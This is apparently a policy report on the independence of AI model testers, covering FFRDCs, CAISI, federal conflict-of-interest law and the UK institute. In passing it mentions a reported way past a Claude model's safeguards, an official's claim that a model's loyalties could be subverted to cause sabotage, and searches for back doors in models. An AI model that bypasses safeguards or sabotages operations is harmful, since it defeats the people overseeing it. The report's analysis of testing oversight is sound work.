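MITRE has worked with technology companies on AI security since at least 2020, when it joined Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and others to publish a catalog of attacks on machine learning systems. The catalog became MITRE ATLAS, which security teams use to plan their defenses. Such collaboration gives MITRE information about attacks without obviously making it dependent on any one company. The main risk is that company contributors could steer attention away from weaknesses in their own products.

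MITRE is also an Nvidia customer. In 2024 it announced a computing system for federal AI work, built with Nvidia equipment at a reported cost of about $20 million. MITRE bought the system as the parent organization of six FFRDCs, through which agencies were to use it. An ordinary purchase gives MITRE little reason to favor Nvidia in a safety test, but the cost of replacing the system could make it less willing to criticize its supplier. Neither of these ties shows that a frontier developer funds MITRE's FFRDCs.

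The Software Engineering Institute published a paper with OpenAI in February 2024 that recommended evaluating language models for cybersecurity with realistic tasks instead of relying on tests of factual knowledge. The institute reported no non-federal research money in fiscal 2025, so there is no sign that OpenAI currently pays for its research. The paper could still raise doubts about neutrality if the institute tested OpenAI's models, because the company helped develop the approach. A second team could reduce this concern by choosing the tasks without OpenAI's involvement.

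The institute's parent, Carnegie Mellon University, has a separate financial tie with Anthropic. In July 2025 the company announced $2 million over three years for energy research and cybersecurity education at the university. The money is a very small amount for a large university and does not go to the FFRDC. It would be a weak reason to disqualify the institute from testing Claude, unless the same staff worked on both the university projects and the testing.

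In March 2025, OpenAI announced a university research program that shared $50 million in grants, computing and model access among about 15 institutions. They include MIT, the parent of Lincoln Laboratory, and Texas A&M, one of the partners in the company that runs Los Alamos. A review of the laboratories' own accounts would not reveal either university's share.

RAND's best-known tie to a frontier developer is indirect, through a philanthropic funder. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic.

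The grants supported RAND's own programs, not the research that federal sponsors commission from its four FFRDCs. The connection to Anthropic is also indirect, since RAND does not profit when Anthropic's shares rise. The connection could influence a test only if the grant-maker favored its main donor's investment and RAND expected to lose money by not cooperating. There is no public evidence of this.

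The grants could also bias RAND in the other direction. Open Philanthropy has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, so a researcher who wanted another grant might have more reason to emphasize a danger than to dismiss it. If a sponsor asks one of RAND's centers to test a frontier model, RAND should tell that sponsor about any large gifts it has received for AI research. The FAR's disclosure duty may not cover these gifts, because they go to the parent organization rather than the center.

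### Which ties would prevent a fair test?

No single answer fits every laboratory, but some ties present a clear risk of impaired objectivity while others are probably manageable.

| Tie | Does it create a stake in the result? | What a sponsor could do |
|---|---|---|
| The testing group depends on the developer's credits or discount | Yes | Pay the normal price or use another laboratory |
| The testers helped build the safeguard | Yes | Give the test to a team that did not |
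| Other groups in the laboratory rely on the model | Possibly, through management | Have a second laboratory repeat the test |
| The center wrote a testing method with the developer | Possibly | Choose the tasks independently |
| The parent receives a small gift for unrelated work | Probably not | Record it and keep the staff separate |
| The parent receives grants from an investor in the developer | Weak and indirect | Require disclosure for each AI test |

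A laboratory may be more neutral if several developers donate tools to it. A laboratory that receives tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can replace one company's products more easily than a laboratory with a single supplier, and has less reason to favor one of the three over the others. But it may still treat all three more favorably than a developer that gave nothing, or avoid findings that would lead the government to restrict frontier AI in general.

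### Why laboratories might need these ties

A laboratory with no ties to developers would arguably be a worse tester. Evaluators need practice with a model to find out what it can do, and an inexperienced team could easily mistake its own poor technique for a limit on the model's abilities. The developer's engineers may know which tools and settings produce the strongest performance, and a laboratory without their help might declare a dangerous model safe.

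The Energy Department also has knowledge that developers lack. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that the government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain security risks. A company cannot easily hire people to supply that expertise when the relevant facts about nuclear weapons are classified. The classifier project combined Anthropic's system with the NNSA's knowledge, and neither side could have done it nearly as well alone.

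Early access is also useful because a tester that first sees a model on release day can only report a danger after the public has access to it. OpenAI plans to give selected laboratory leaders new models and features in advance so they can prepare evaluations and research projects.

These arguments support cooperation on testing but do not justify every tie in the inventory. The NNSA needed access to Claude to find its weaknesses and help from Anthropic's engineers to build the classifier, but not a discount on unrelated research. Likewise, Los Alamos can learn how OpenAI's models behave in a biology laboratory without accepting free coding tools for its physicists.

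The laboratories have enough staff to divide some of this work among themselves. For example, Los Alamos could design a biology test with advice from OpenAI, and a team at another laboratory could choose the final tasks and score the model. That team would benefit from what Los Alamos had learned, but it would still have to pay for its own access to OpenAI's models and check how much the rest of its laboratory relied on them.

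## Are the rules on shares, outside posts and job moves stricter for civil servants or for FFRDC staff?

The rules are much stricter for civil servants. A federal employee who tests a model while owning a large stake in its developer may be committing a crime, while an FFRDC employee who does the same might break a contract term, an employer's policy or no rule at all. The FAR requires a center to be free of organizational conflicts, but a scientist's shares are a personal interest, not the organization's.

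### The criminal ban for federal employees

The central rule is section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It prohibits executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advice, recommendations and investigations all count as taking part, so the ban can cover a tester who has no say in what the government does with the result. A deliberate violation carries up to five years in prison.

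The ban also treats some other parties' interests as the employee's own: those of a spouse, a minor child, any organization the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and any company with which the employee is negotiating about a job. A civil servant who starts discussing a job with OpenAI therefore has to stop testing OpenAI's models, even if they own no shares in the company.

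Whether the rules cover a piece of work depends on how closely it concerns particular companies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes a matter involving specific parties as typically a proceeding that affects their legal rights, or a transaction between identified parties. A test of an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer would probably qualify. A benchmark for all frontier developers might be a "matter of general applicability", which section 208 also covers but with looser exemptions. General research on how to measure a model's abilities would probably not be a particular matter.

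The work must also have a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. According to FEDweek, the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules for the executive branch, has advised that the effect does not have to appear in the share price. A test that could lead officials to delay a product would probably meet this standard. It is less clear that a research report with no planned use would meet it, but an employee who wrongly assumed it did not would risk prosecution.

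### Thresholds, waivers and divestiture

Small holdings are exempt. In 2002 the government raised the limit for shares in a company that is a party to the matter from $5,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2002). *5 C.F.R. Subpart B—Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* sets a separate limit for sector funds, which concentrate on one industry.

| Holding | Limit for taking part |
|---|---|
| Publicly traded shares in companies that are parties to the matter | $15,000 in total |
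| Publicly traded shares in other companies that the matter affects | $25,000 in total |
| Funds concentrated in the affected industry | $50,000 in total |
| Shares in a private company | No exemption for small holdings |

The last row matters for AI because start-up employees may hold their company's shares for years before they can sell them on a stock exchange. A civil servant with $5,000 of shares in a private developer could be barred from a test that a colleague with $14,000 of shares in a publicly traded one could perform.

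An employee above the limit can ask for a waiver. To grant it, the official responsible for the employee's appointment must decide in advance, in writing and after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. The agency must give the public a copy on request, although it may withhold some information. By contrast, the FAR does not require an agency to publish its waiver of an organizational conflict.

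The employee can also sell the shares. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets an official postpone capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into permitted investments such as Treasury securities or diversified funds. In August 2025 the office issued guidance on certificates for private sales and installment sales, which could help someone leaving a privately held developer.

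### Former employers, outside pay and disclosure

Federal impartiality rules generally cover an employee's dealings with a former employer for one year, even if the employee has sold the company's shares. If a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should stay out of matters in which that company is a party unless the agency gives permission. When deciding whether to give permission under *5 C.F.R. Subpart E—Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, the agency weighs its interest in the employee's participation against the possible damage to public confidence.

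The restriction is tougher if the company gave the departing employee a special payment. *Outside Pay for Government Duties* explains that an "extraordinary payment" of more than $10,000 before someone enters government bars that person, normally for two years, from certain matters involving the former employer. The bar could apply if a developer learned that a researcher was joining the government and released the researcher's shares early as a favor.

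Section 209 of the criminal code also prohibits outside pay for government work. For example, a developer could not top up a civil servant's salary to make a job at CAISI more attractive. If it did, both the developer and the employee could face penalties.

Agencies find many conflicts through financial disclosure. Employees file public reports on Form 278 and confidential ones on Form 450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*. Most high-ranking officials must report publicly, and their reports cover the holdings of spouses and dependent children, according to the Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. Some rank-and-file employees file confidentially. So the public could probably see the holdings of the head of CAISSI, but not those of the person who runs a particular test.

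The administration's new Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career employees whom it can dismiss more easily, should do little to change this. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) keeps the previous disclosure status of each position that moves into the category.

### Limits after leaving government

Section 207 restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, but it does not generally stop them from taking the job. Former employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter in which they took part personally and substantially. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment* explains that the ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility during their last year of service. Former senior employees also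 may not lobby their old agency for one year. The pay threshold for senior status is 86.5 percent of a rate set for high-ranking officials.

These limits mainly cover appearing before officials and communicating with them. A tester could leave CAISSI on Friday, join a developer on Monday and help its engineers prepare for the next evaluation, provided the tester did not contact the government for the company or disclose protected information. The prospect of such a job could influence a test long before negotiations begin, but section 208 does not cover a tester who only hopes for a job.

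### What binds FFRDC staff

None of these statutes normally applies to FFRDC staff, because they work for the operator, not the executive branch. Their obligations come from the operator's policies and its contract with the sponsor. An operator can require staff to disclose their shares, sell them or stay out of a test. It can dismiss someone who lies, but it cannot impose a criminal penalty. Different operators can set different limits.

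The FAR has one set of rules on contractor employees' personal conflicts of interest, in Subpart 3.11. It covers employees who support or advise an agency on buying goods and services, including by planning a purchase, writing its requirements or evaluating bids. A conflict can arise from shares, another job, a gift or negotiations about future employment. The contractor must collect information about these employees' financial interests, keep them off tasks where they have a conflict, and report violations to the contracting officer.

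**This rule covers a model tester only if the test supports a government purchase.** An FFRDC employee who compares two chatbots for an agency that is choosing between them is helping to evaluate what the agency will buy. If the agency instead asks whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, and does not plan to buy the model, the rule probably does not apply, even though this test may have much larger consequences for the developer.

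The Energy Department has had a broader standard for its laboratories. Its acquisition regulation has long included a provision against assigning contractor employees to evaluate the technical work of an organization in which they have a significant financial interest. The provision fits AI testing well and applies whether or not a purchase is involved. However, it does not define "significant" in dollars, and a sponsor would need to check that the operator's current contract still includes it.

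Another gap is that Section 209 would not stop a developer from paying an FFRDC scientist as a part-time consultant. Most operators would presumably require approval for such work, but the managers who approve it may want a good relationship with the developer.

### Staff lent to the government

An FFRDC employee can become subject to the federal rules by moving temporarily to an agency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, certain nonprofits and FFRDCs. An assignment can last up to two years and may be extended for two more. The borrowed employee often stays on the home organization's payroll, and the agency can reimburse some or all of the cost.

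During the assignment, the main criminal conflict statutes apply, including section 208. Section 208 covers the employee's shares, and it also covers the home organization's interests because the employee still works there. A scientist on loan from the Software Engineering Institute to CAISSI could not help decide whether CAISSI should give the institute a testing contract. The scientist might also have to stay out of a test if its result would directly affect money that Carnegie Mellon, the institute's parent, receives from the developer.

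The Act does not let a for-profit AI developer lend its employees to the government. But the government can recruit them in other ways, and one recent program lets them keep their ties to the company.

### Example: a researcher who owns shares in the developer

A researcher left developer A, a publicly traded company, two years ago with vested shares, which she owns outright. They were worth $100,000 when they vested and are now worth $400,000. The government wants her to measure whether A's unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack, and a bad result could delay the launch.

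**As a civil servant at CAISSI**, she cannot simply accept the test, because her holding is almost 27 times the $15,000 limit. She can refuse it, ask for a waiver or sell at least $385,000 of shares. A waiver would be hard to justify for a holding this large. Selling everything would be safer than keeping exactly $15,000, since any rise in the price would put her over the limit again.

If she sells everything, her taxable gain is:

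$400,000 − $100,000 = $300,000

At a capital gains rate of 20 percent, the federal tax would be $60,000. She could postpone it with a certificate of divestiture, which she would need to request before selling. The one-year impartiality period for her former employer has already ended, so she could probably do the test once she has sold the shares.

If she kept the shares, she might not be free to test A's rivals either. A poor result for developer B could benefit A, and her holding exceeds the $25,000 limit for companies that are affected but not parties. An ethics official would have to decide whether the benefit to A was direct and predictable enough to disqualify her. It probably would be if the test compared A and B head-to-head for a government contract.

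**As an FFRDC employee**, she faces no criminal ban. The FAR's personal conflict rule does not apply either, because the agency is not buying A's model. If she works at an Energy Department laboratory whose contract includes the conduct provision, the laboratory should give the test to someone else. At another center, whether she can run the test might depend entirely on the operator's policy.

Suppose the policy requires her to report the shares to her supervisor, who can then approve a plan to manage the conflict. He has only three experts on AI and hacking, so he lets her do the test and asks a colleague to review it. This may be reasonable, and the review could catch an obvious error. But the sponsor might never learn about the shares, and the colleague might not notice that she stopped looking for stronger prompts a week too early.

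The operator could instead insist that she sell. She would owe the $60,000 immediately, because only executive branch officials and their close families can get certificates of divestiture. A strict FFRDC policy could cost her more in the short term than the federal rule would.

If the center lent her to CAISSI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, section 208 would apply to her during the assignment. Work that the center had approved a month earlier could then be a crime, even though her shares and the test were the same.

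### People who have moved between these bodies

The best-known recent case is Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom the Commerce Department chose to lead CAISI in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had just realized he used to work at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) instead reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department selected someone else.

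None of these accounts mentions a breach of the ethics rules. Past employment at Anthropic did not disqualify Burns under section 208. Normally, he would have sold any shares and stayed out of matters involving Anthropic for a year. Staying out might have been awkward for the head of a center that tests Anthropic's models, but the agency could have authorized him to take part in some of those matters. The administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the case is better evidence of political control over appointments than of strict ethics enforcement.

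His successor, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, which operates an FFRDC for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. MITRE (2021) announced that he would lead 1,100 staff and several of its innovation centers. If CAISI had considered giving work to MITRE soon after he arrived, the impartiality rule might have required him to recuse himself. This tie was less troubling than shares in a developer, because MITRE was a possible supplier of tests and not a company whose models CAISI examined.

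While at MITRE, Fall also joined the board of CRDF Global, a nonprofit (Cooper, 2024). A MITRE executive could hold such a post if MITRE allowed it. In government, section 208 would have treated the nonprofit's financial interests as his own while he sat on its board. There is no public evidence that he broke any rule. He resigned from CAISI in July 2026, and a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary.

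Two earlier cases involve Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. In 2023, Anthropic named Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, among the first five trustees. Anthropic said the trustees had no financial interest in the company. Their possible conflict came from helping to govern it.

Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to prevent potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic. Section 208 did not require him to leave, because he was not a federal employee. The Defense Department's rule on FFRDC board members probably did not either, since it covers seats on a company's board and the trust is a separate body. The decision was sensible, but it depended on the judgment of Matheny and RAND. The Institute for Defense Analyses faced a similar question in 2006, when its president sat on the board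 of a defense supplier.

Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. If he had stayed a trustee, section 208 would have treated any financial interest of the trust as his own. For a year after he resigned, the impartiality rule probably still gave the institute a reason to review his involvement in tests of Anthropic's models.

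People have also moved from the institute to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Section 207 allows such a move but limits a former official's contacts with the government on the new employer's behalf. It would not apply to a scientist who made a similar move from an FFRDC, so any waiting period would have to come from the operator's policy or the scientist's employment contract.

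### Do strict rules keep out the best testers?

The strongest argument for looser rules is that the government needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them hold shares. The Federation of American Scientists notes that equity in private companies can complicate government employment, and argues that an FFRDC could attract researchers who would not join the civil service. The proposed National AI Laboratory could hire them under its operator's policies rather than section 208.

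A sponsor can let an FFRDC pay more than the civil service without also allowing looser ethics rules. The FFRDC could still require a researcher to sell her shares in a developer before she tests its model. This would not attract people who expect their shares to rise by millions of dollars, but those people have the largest stake in the test results.

The government has also tried to make its own rules less of a deterrent. In 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, which recruits early-career engineers and borrows managers from technology companies for one or two years. The managers take unpaid leave and remain employees of their companies. The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

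Many of these managers have restricted stock units, which become shares over several years if the person stays with the company. The Office of Personnel Management argued that forcing recruits to give them up would be unworkable. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that units awarded before government service can generally keep vesting during it, on the grounds that the company is paying for past work and would also let the units vest during other kinds of leave.

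The opinion offers limited reassurance for AI testing. It assumes that recruits will not make policy and will stay out of any matter affecting their company, and that the company is large, publicly traded and diversified. It does not consider the special problems of start-up shares. It also warns that a company's substantial dealings with a small agency could be a concern. CAISSI is small, and testing a few developers' models is a large part of its work.

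Recruits also cannot sell unvested units. An OpenAI manager on leave could therefore work on government software but should not test OpenAI's models, and would be a questionable choice to test rivals' models. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. Scott Kupor, who directs the personnel office, has been more relaxed, saying "I think we can deal with the ethics issues" (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline*, 2026).

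Recusal is a compromise that works better in a large team. If five of a center's 12 testers own shares in developer A, the other seven can test A's model while the five work on something else. But if only two of the 12 understand biological weapons and both own shares in A, recusal leaves the center without that expertise. It would have to borrow a specialist, ask one of the two to sell their shares, or let them run the test, disclose the conflict and have another laboratory repeat the work.

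A sponsor that wants an FFRDC to test frontier models could copy the most useful federal rules into the contract. For each person who designs, runs or approves a test, it could require the operator to:

- collect a list of shares, unvested stock, outside posts and recent employers, including a spouse's holdings, and give the sponsor a copy
- apply the federal limits on shares, with any exception in writing
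- remove anyone who is discussing a job with a frontier developer from tests of that company and its close rivals
- set a waiting period before a tester can work on evaluations for a developer whose model the tester has examined.

These terms would still lack criminal penalties, and some researchers would refuse them. The operator could keep more of its recruits by applying the terms only to testing staff and compensating them for the tax on a required sale. In the example above, the compensation would cost at most $60,000 plus any tax on it, which is small compared with the harm from a biased test of a dangerous model.

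## How independent is an in-government institute of developers and of its own government?

An in-government institute needs access to developers' models, though not their money, and neither the American nor the British institute can demand that access. Each also depends on its government for its budget, leaders and existence. During 2026 the Trump administration changed CAISI's leadership, drew its staff closer to the White House and removed a rule against political interference with its findings.

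### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement was a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

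Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST said when it announced the new agreements that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older ones to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that both older partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums.

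The agreements allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST's announcements mention no notice period for a company that wants to withdraw, no minimum time for a test and no power to delay a release. The stated aims include "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to fix.

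The public has few ways to check how well this works. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing or include all frontier developers. The Commerce Department also deleted details of the May agreements from its website without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

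### What a tester loses when a developer withdraws

A company that leaves a voluntary agreement faces no penalty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* made this point in 2024 by contrasting the new memorandums with a California safety bill that would have punished violations.

If a developer withdrew, CAISSI would lose early access to the company's models, access to versions with reduced safeguards, and help from the company's engineers. It could still pay for ordinary access to a model after its release, but the safeguards would be in place, and the company's terms of use might forbid some of the most important tests. If the company offered the model only to selected customers, CAISSI might not get it.

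Public funding gives CAISI's staff less reason to please any particular developer. If a developer that paid a private evaluator $2 million a year ended the arrangement, the evaluator would lose the money as well as the access, and might have to dismiss staff. If a developer stopped working with CAISI, the staff would keep their salaries and could test another company's model.

However, the fear of losing access could affect a test even if no company ever withdrew. Suppose CAISSI's testers want two more weeks with a model, but the developer has already set a launch date and plans to release a more powerful model in four months. The testers might settle for the time they have rather than risk losing early access to the next model. The public would learn that CAISSI had completed another evaluation, but not that its testers had wanted more time.

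Developers also have reasons to stay in their agreements, which may help them win government customers and avoid surprises from regulators. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of "political insurance" for businesses choosing among AI suppliers. A developer that left could lose these advantages, which gives CAISI some leverage. But that leverage comes from the government's influence over the companies, so CAISI has it only while the government supports the institute.

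### Examiner and point of contact

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. The role should make it easier for CAISI to get models and technical help. It also makes the office that looks for faults in a company's product responsible for maintaining a good relationship with that company.

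According to NIST, CAISI's mandate is to examine demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, compare American and foreign models, and look for back doors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' systems. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

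These duties give CAISI a stake in the success of American AI. It has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to Google, but it might find it awkward to report that a Chinese model had better safeguards than either company's. Its supporters value it partly for its criticism of Chinese products. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised its research on flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and said the research helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The research may be entirely accurate, but a reader comparing an American model with a Chinese one still has reason to seek a second opinion.

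### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the June 2 executive order to which Liu's plan responds, gave other agencies the lead in judging AI models' hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the classified benchmarks, in consultation with the White House and Commerce. A model that the NSA director places above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

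The early access is voluntary, and the order bars using this process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. It requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service points out that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short. The order provides no new money.

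The order does not mention CAISSI. Commerce, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the parties that the three lead agencies must consult. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations, so an intelligence agency now makes the most consequential decisions about hacking. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House that month over who should review powerful models before release.

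Like CAISI, the NSA depends on developers' consent, but its position is stronger. It has classified expertise that companies cannot buy, and its parent, the Defense Department, is a major customer, so a developer would probably think carefully before refusing it a model. The disadvantage is that the department also has its own interests in the AI it buys, and disputes with suppliers.

Calling an arrangement "voluntary" may do little to protect a company. Within two weeks of the order, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. Anthropic said officials had cited unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House that researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5. The warning may have been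 sound, but Amazon was not a neutral source because it invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. A government with a trusted testing body could have asked it to check the claim before acting.

### Money and leadership

If one experienced tester costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, CAISSI's whole annual budget would pay for:

$10 million ÷ $400,000 = 25 testers

That would leave nothing for computing, management or secure facilities. Liu's proposed program at Defense Department FFRDCs would cost two to five times CAISSI's entire allocation in each year after its first.

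A small public budget makes an institute easier for its government to control, because officials can threaten its work by withholding a sum so small that few people outside the institute would notice. A small budget can also make the institute more dependent on developers. If it cannot afford enough computing, it has a stronger reason to accept free model use, and if it has few specialists, it relies more on the developer's engineers to explain its test results.

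CAISSI has also had no permanent director since Burns and Fall left. Fall resigned in July 2026, and Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce told Axios then that it expected to name a new director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the post was still vacant.

An acting director can run good tests, and Raman has some authority within the department because he heads NIST. But he also has to manage that much larger agency. A permanent director would have more time to resist an unreasonable request and would be more clearly responsible for doing so.

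### Reporting to the White House

In the November Associated Press article that ABC News published, two former government officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

The article does not name the office, but the arrangement is probably part of the October plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce made it necessary to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people deciding AI policy.

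Better coordination is a reasonable aim, since an agency testing a model for hacking and another testing it for biological weapons both need the right version in time. However, Kratsios and Cairncross also make policy that CAISI's findings could call into question. In July 2025, Kratsios argued that NIST should go "back to basics" on standards and leave safety evaluation aside, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He may have changed his mind, but CAISI's staff would have reason to wonder whether he wants them to find problems.

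Because the White House's role is informal, a suggestion from a senior official could also have the same effect as an instruction without leaving a record. A law or published order defining that role would let Congress see who had the authority to change a test or delay a report.

ABC News reports in general terms that some people see closeness to the president as an advantage, since it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this argument some support. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. A body with that backing could recruit quickly and persuade companies to take it seriously.

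CAISSI might gain in the same way, since a developer would find it harder to refuse a request from the White House. But so far it has had closer supervision without any announced increase in its budget. The additional influence would also make it more independent of developers but less independent of the president. This would be a poor trade for a tester whose findings may embarrass both, unless a rule protected those findings.

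### The change to the scientific integrity policy

The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy applies to all its agencies, including NIST and therefore CAISI. The January 2025 version, in force until August 2026, sought to ensure that officials did not suppress, delay or alter scientific findings "for political purposes". It banned interference in scientific work without a scientific justification and called for independent review where appropriate.

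Commerce removed this language in an unannounced revision dated August 19, 2026. The new text also no longer describes protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of scientific integrity, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the change "eliminates the guardrails" against political interference in the department's science and statistics.

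The Commerce Department's change had no apparent connection to AI. It came a day after the Census Bureau, another Commerce agency, published an unusual report about voting by noncitizens. NPR gives no example of officials altering a CAISI evaluation, and the revision does not permit them to. But a CAISI scientist who objected to a political edit could no longer cite a clear departmental ban.

A federal rule also protects statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau by requiring their work to be objective and free from undue influence. CAISI is not a statistical agency, so the rule would not protect it. The revised policy also created a new system for investigating alleged violations. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that it leaves many opportunities to pressure staff to reach particular conclusions.

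### How a quarrel with a developer could bias a test

The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows why political independence matters even to a company that wants strict testing. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to require AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February, and Trump announced that the government would cancel the company's contract. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*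 (2026).

Officials also gave a technical reason for the label. Emil Michael, an under secretary, argued that someone could subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during an important operation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The newsletter noted that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced an equivalent sanction.

The court rulings of August and September differed because the department had used two separate legal designations. The judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law. The label therefore cannot be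 dismissed as pure retaliation, but the government has a legal and political interest in what testers find about Claude.

There is no public evidence that the dispute has biased CAISI's tests. In May, two months after the Pentagon applied the label, Commerce confirmed that its partnership with Anthropic was continuing. This suggests some separation between the departments, but both answer to the president, and CAISI's officials are now closer to the White House than they were then.

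Evaluations could be biased even if nobody falsified a score. Suppose Claude and a rival model each complete six out of 20 hacking tasks. CAISI could accurately warn that Claude "completed almost a third of the attacks" and report that the rival "failed at 70 percent of them". Officials could also ask CAISI to search for hidden sabotage only in Claude. Any weakness it found would then appear specific to Anthropic, even if every frontier model had it.

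A result favorable to a developer could also be awkward for the institute. If CAISSI found that Claude was unusually hard to subvert, Anthropic would want to use the finding against the Pentagon. A CAISSI official who hoped to keep the White House's support might prefer not to commission that test.

The problem is more direct under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA is part of the department that applied the label. The NSA's director has to decide whether a new Claude model crosses the threshold for dangerous hacking abilities while the department maintains that Claude is a risk to its systems. The two questions are different, and the NSA's specialists may be fair, but Anthropic would still have good reason to want an outside check.

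CAISI could reduce the risk of bias by running the same tests on every developer's models and setting the wording of its ratings in advance. A second test by a body outside the administration, most obviously the UK AI Security Institute, would be more persuasive.

### Is the UK institute more independent?

The UK institute has more money than CAISI, and its government is not a party to the dispute with Anthropic. But the institute has no more power than CAISI to demand a model.

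| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Place in government | NIST, within the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Agreements with five American companies | Voluntary access from leading developers |
| Staff | Mainly civil servants | Mainly civil servants |

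The larger budget lets the institute employ more specialists and pay for more of its own computing, so it should need less help from developers. Like CAISI, it recruits from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, who became one of its research directors in 2024, came from Google DeepMind and earlier worked at OpenAI. The institute's civil servants must follow a code that requires objectivity and political impartiality, but ministers still control its budget and priorities.

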